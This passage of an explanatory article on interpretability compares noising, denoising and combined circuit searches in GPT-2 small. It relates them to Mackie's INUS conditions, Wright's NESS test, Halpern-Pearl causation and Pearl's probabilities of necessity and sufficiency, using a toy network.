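| Edge pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

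All nine circuits are the same size, so the improvement does not come from removing more of the model. Most of it comes from denoising, and adding noising lowers the accuracy only a little further. Noising is still worth keeping for faithfulness, because combined circuits, averaged over the three methods, performed the task on their own about as well as noising circuits and clearly better than denoising circuits.

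They also did better on knockout completeness, which compares the circuit with the full model after removing the same parts from both. Across 30 randomly chosen sets of parts, the average gap was 0.3 for the combined method and between 1.2 and 1.6 for the original searches.

Finally, the combined search gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each search 30 times with different random seeds and counted the connections that differed between two circuits. For indirect object circuits of 1,000 connections, the combined search reduced this count by about 22 with ACDC, 5 with edge attribution patching and 90 with edge pruning. A search that requires only one connection from each OR gate can include a different one on each run, and including all of them removes this variation. The reductions are modest for circuits of this size, so other sources of variation may remain.

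### When the labels are wrong

A connection's label depends on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, it will include weak additive connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the rule will mislabel them as AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, the rule will mislabel additive connections as OR. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 connections with denoising circuits of 60 to 140. Errors were lowest when the two circuits were nearly the same size, so Chen and colleagues use equal sizes throughout.

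If the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of connections, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. The method will therefore report as many AND connections as OR connections in any model. The share of additive connections also varied with the search method. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to read these proportions as facts about GPT-2.

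Greedy searches such as ACDC can also cause connections to be mislabeled. Chen and colleagues explain that a greedy noising search usually finds one connection of an OR gate, because once it has removed the others, the gate depends on the last one. Denoising finds that connection too, so their rule would label it additive, even though it is interchangeable with the connections labeled OR.

The labels also depend on the measure. As shown earlier, A looks additive in the toy network if we record the score, but looks like part of an AND arrangement if we record only whether the behavior is present. Chen and colleagues' rule gives A the same two labels. It correctly assigns B1 and B2 to an OR gate when we record the score, but misses both when we record only whether the behavior is present. Similarly, Chen and colleagues mention that greedy denoising can miss OR gates that lie beneath an AND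 gate.

They also acknowledge that networks may contain other gates, such as XOR. A three-input XOR gate outputs 1 when all three inputs are on and 0 when all are off. Corrupting any one input changes the output from 1 to 0, and restoring any one changes it from 0 to 1. Both tests therefore detect all three inputs, so under the rule they count as additive. But corrupting two of them leaves the output at 1, which no additive gate would do.

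### A necessary part of a sufficient set

The philosopher Mackie (1965) addressed the same problem in *Causes and Conditions*, using the example of a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together sufficient, and the other two would not have been sufficient without the short circuit.

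Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. More formally, A is an INUS condition of P if there are some X and Y such that

P occurs exactly when (A AND X) OR Y,

and neither A nor X is sufficient for P alone. Here X is the rest of the set that A belongs to, and Y covers all the other ways in which P can come about.

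"Necessary" here means only that the set fails without the part, though another part might work as well in its place. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, describes Mackie's 1974 version of the theory with the less misleading word "non-redundant".

Lawyers use a similar definition. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. This is a single-part ablation test, and it fails when two people each independently do enough to cause the harm. In *Causation in Tort Law*, Wright (1985) proposed asking instead whether the act was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces the idea to Mackie and to the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré.

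In the toy network, the behavior occurs exactly when (A AND B1) OR (A AND B2). All three parts are INUS conditions:

| Part | Rest of its set (X) | Other ways to get the behavior (Y) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B1 | A AND B2 |
| B1 | A | A AND B2 |
| B2 | A | A AND B1 |

A is in both sufficient sets, so it is necessary, but Mackie allows an INUS condition to be necessary too. For a monotone test, the INUS definition gives the same answer as the lenient rule from the discussion of minimal sets, which counts a part if it belongs to at least one minimal set.

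Mackie requires more before saying that a factor caused a particular event. First, the factor and the rest of its set must have been present. Second, no sufficient set without the factor may have been present. If A, B1 and B2 are all working, B1 fails the second requirement because A and B2 are sufficient without it. Only A passes, which is also the result of ablating one part at a time. Wright's test doesn't have the second requirement, so it counts B1 and B2 as causes even when both are working.

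### How this differs from the minimality score

Wang and colleagues' minimality score is close to the NESS test. B1 passes because removing it makes a large difference once another set K, here B2, has been removed. Without B2, A and B1 form a sufficient set in which B1 is necessary.

Unlike the NESS test, Wang and colleagues' minimality test doesn't require what remains after removing K to be sufficient. Suppose a circuit contains only B1. Removing B1 lowers the circuit's score from 0.5 to 0, so B1 passes the minimality test, although the circuit never produces the behavior. B1 fails the NESS test because the circuit contains no sufficient set. It would pass the NESS test only if A were available too.

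Another complication is that Mackie's conditions can include absences, such as the lack of a sprinkler. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding condition might be that a negative name mover is inactive. A keep-only test silences everything outside the circuit, so it creates these absences without specifying each one.

This can change which parts qualify. In Niels and Iván's example, node A performs the task, and two other nodes output −1 and +1 and cancel. A passes a keep-only test by itself, so the canceling nodes belong to no minimal sufficient circuit. But A doesn't guarantee the right output, because the output is wrong when only one of the canceling nodes is on. In Mackie's terms, "A and both canceling nodes are on" is therefore a minimal sufficient condition, and both canceling nodes are INUS conditions. Researchers can exclude them by defining a sufficient set as the components kept on while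 everything else is switched off.

### Parts that could have done the work

An INUS condition may be a part that did nothing on the input in question. Suppose B2 is a backup that stays idle unless B1 fails. The set {A, B2} is still sufficient, because B2 takes over when B1 is removed. B2 therefore qualifies as an INUS condition even if it was idle on that input.

Wright's later article *Once More into the Bramble Bush* requires the sufficiency in the NESS test to be causal, not merely analytical or empirical. This requirement presumably excludes the idle backup, because the process that leads from B2 to the output never ran. But the requirement doesn't give experimenters a way to determine which process ran.

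The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl answer this with a model of how each variable depends on the others. In Halpern's 2015 version, a factor is a cause of an outcome if changing it, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, would have changed the outcome. If no single factor qualifies, a group of factors can be a cause, provided that no smaller group within it meets the same condition.

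In the rock-throwing example, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's never touches the bottle. If we hold "Billy's rock does not hit" fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so the definition counts her throw as a cause. If we take away Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still breaks the bottle whatever we hold fixed, so his throw is not a cause.

The equivalent experiment in a network is to ablate a part while freezing some of the others at their activations from the intact run. Gong and colleagues did this when they removed GPT-2 small's name movers and froze the backup heads. In the toy network, the criteria give these answers:

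| Case | Part | Does ablating it alone stop the behavior? | In some minimal sufficient set? | Cause under the 2015 definition? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B1 and B2 both working | B1 | no | yes | only together with B2 |
| B2 idle until B1 fails | B1 | no | yes | yes |
| B2 idle until B1 fails | B2 | no | yes | no |

When both parts are working, {B1, B2} is a cause as a group, and this group is also one of the network's minimal blocking sets. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 version instead counts B1 and B2 as separate causes, because it lets us, within certain limits, set other variables to values they did not have. We can then switch B2 off and see that the outcome depends on B1.

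The definition also handles the chain where E feeds L, in which freezing every other component hid E's effect. It counts E as a cause if any permitted choice of frozen components reveals that effect, and in this chain the effect appears when no components are frozen.

Because of that permissiveness, a component can count as a cause even if it never affects the output of the intact network. In McGrath and colleagues' example of erasure, a component contributes x and the rest of the network always responds with −x, so the output is always 0. If we freeze the response at −1 and change x from 1 to 0, the output changes from 0 to −1, and the component counts as a cause of the output being 0. A denoising test would have shown no effect, so freezing can't replace that test. Like other ablations, freezing may also combine activations that never occur together in normal use.

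Leaving out an idle backup also makes sense only for explaining a particular output, not for deleting a capability.

### Probabilities instead of verdicts

All these definitions give a yes or no for each part, but a part may be decisive on some prompts and irrelevant on others. Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, defined earlier, measure how often a part is necessary or sufficient, but each covers only some of the prompts. A third quantity, the probability of necessity and sufficiency, is the probability across all prompts that the behavior would occur with the part on and would not occur with it off.

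Suppose each part of the toy network works on half of all prompts, independently of the others. B1 makes the difference exactly when A works and B2 does not, which happens on a quarter of the prompts. A makes the difference whenever at least one of B1 and B2 works, which happens on three quarters of them.

| Part | Necessity | Sufficiency | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B1 (or B2) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

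The last column is not the product of the other two. Tian and Pearl show that it is a weighted sum:

both = P(part on, behavior present) × necessity + P(part off, behavior absent) × sufficiency.

For B1, the part is on and the behavior is present on 1/4 of prompts, and the part is off and the behavior is absent on 3/8. The formula gives 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/8 × 1/3 = 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, which matches the direct count.

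These values depend on the set of prompts as well as on the part. If A always works and B2 never does, B1's probability of being both necessary and sufficient rises to 1. If B2 always works, that probability falls to 0, although B1 is still an INUS condition.

An experimenter can measure the combined probability directly by running every prompt twice, once with the component on and once with it off, and calculating the fraction of prompts on which the behavior appears only with the component on. The difference in overall success rates is smaller than this probability if switching the component on ever prevents the behavior. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, switching it on produces the behavior on 30 and prevents it on 20. The success rate rises by only 10 percentage points, but the probability of necessity and sufficiency is 0.30.

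The experimenter still has to decide what "on" and "off" mean. On a prompt where a head would normally be inactive, its "on" value must come from another prompt, and the choice of that prompt may change the probability.
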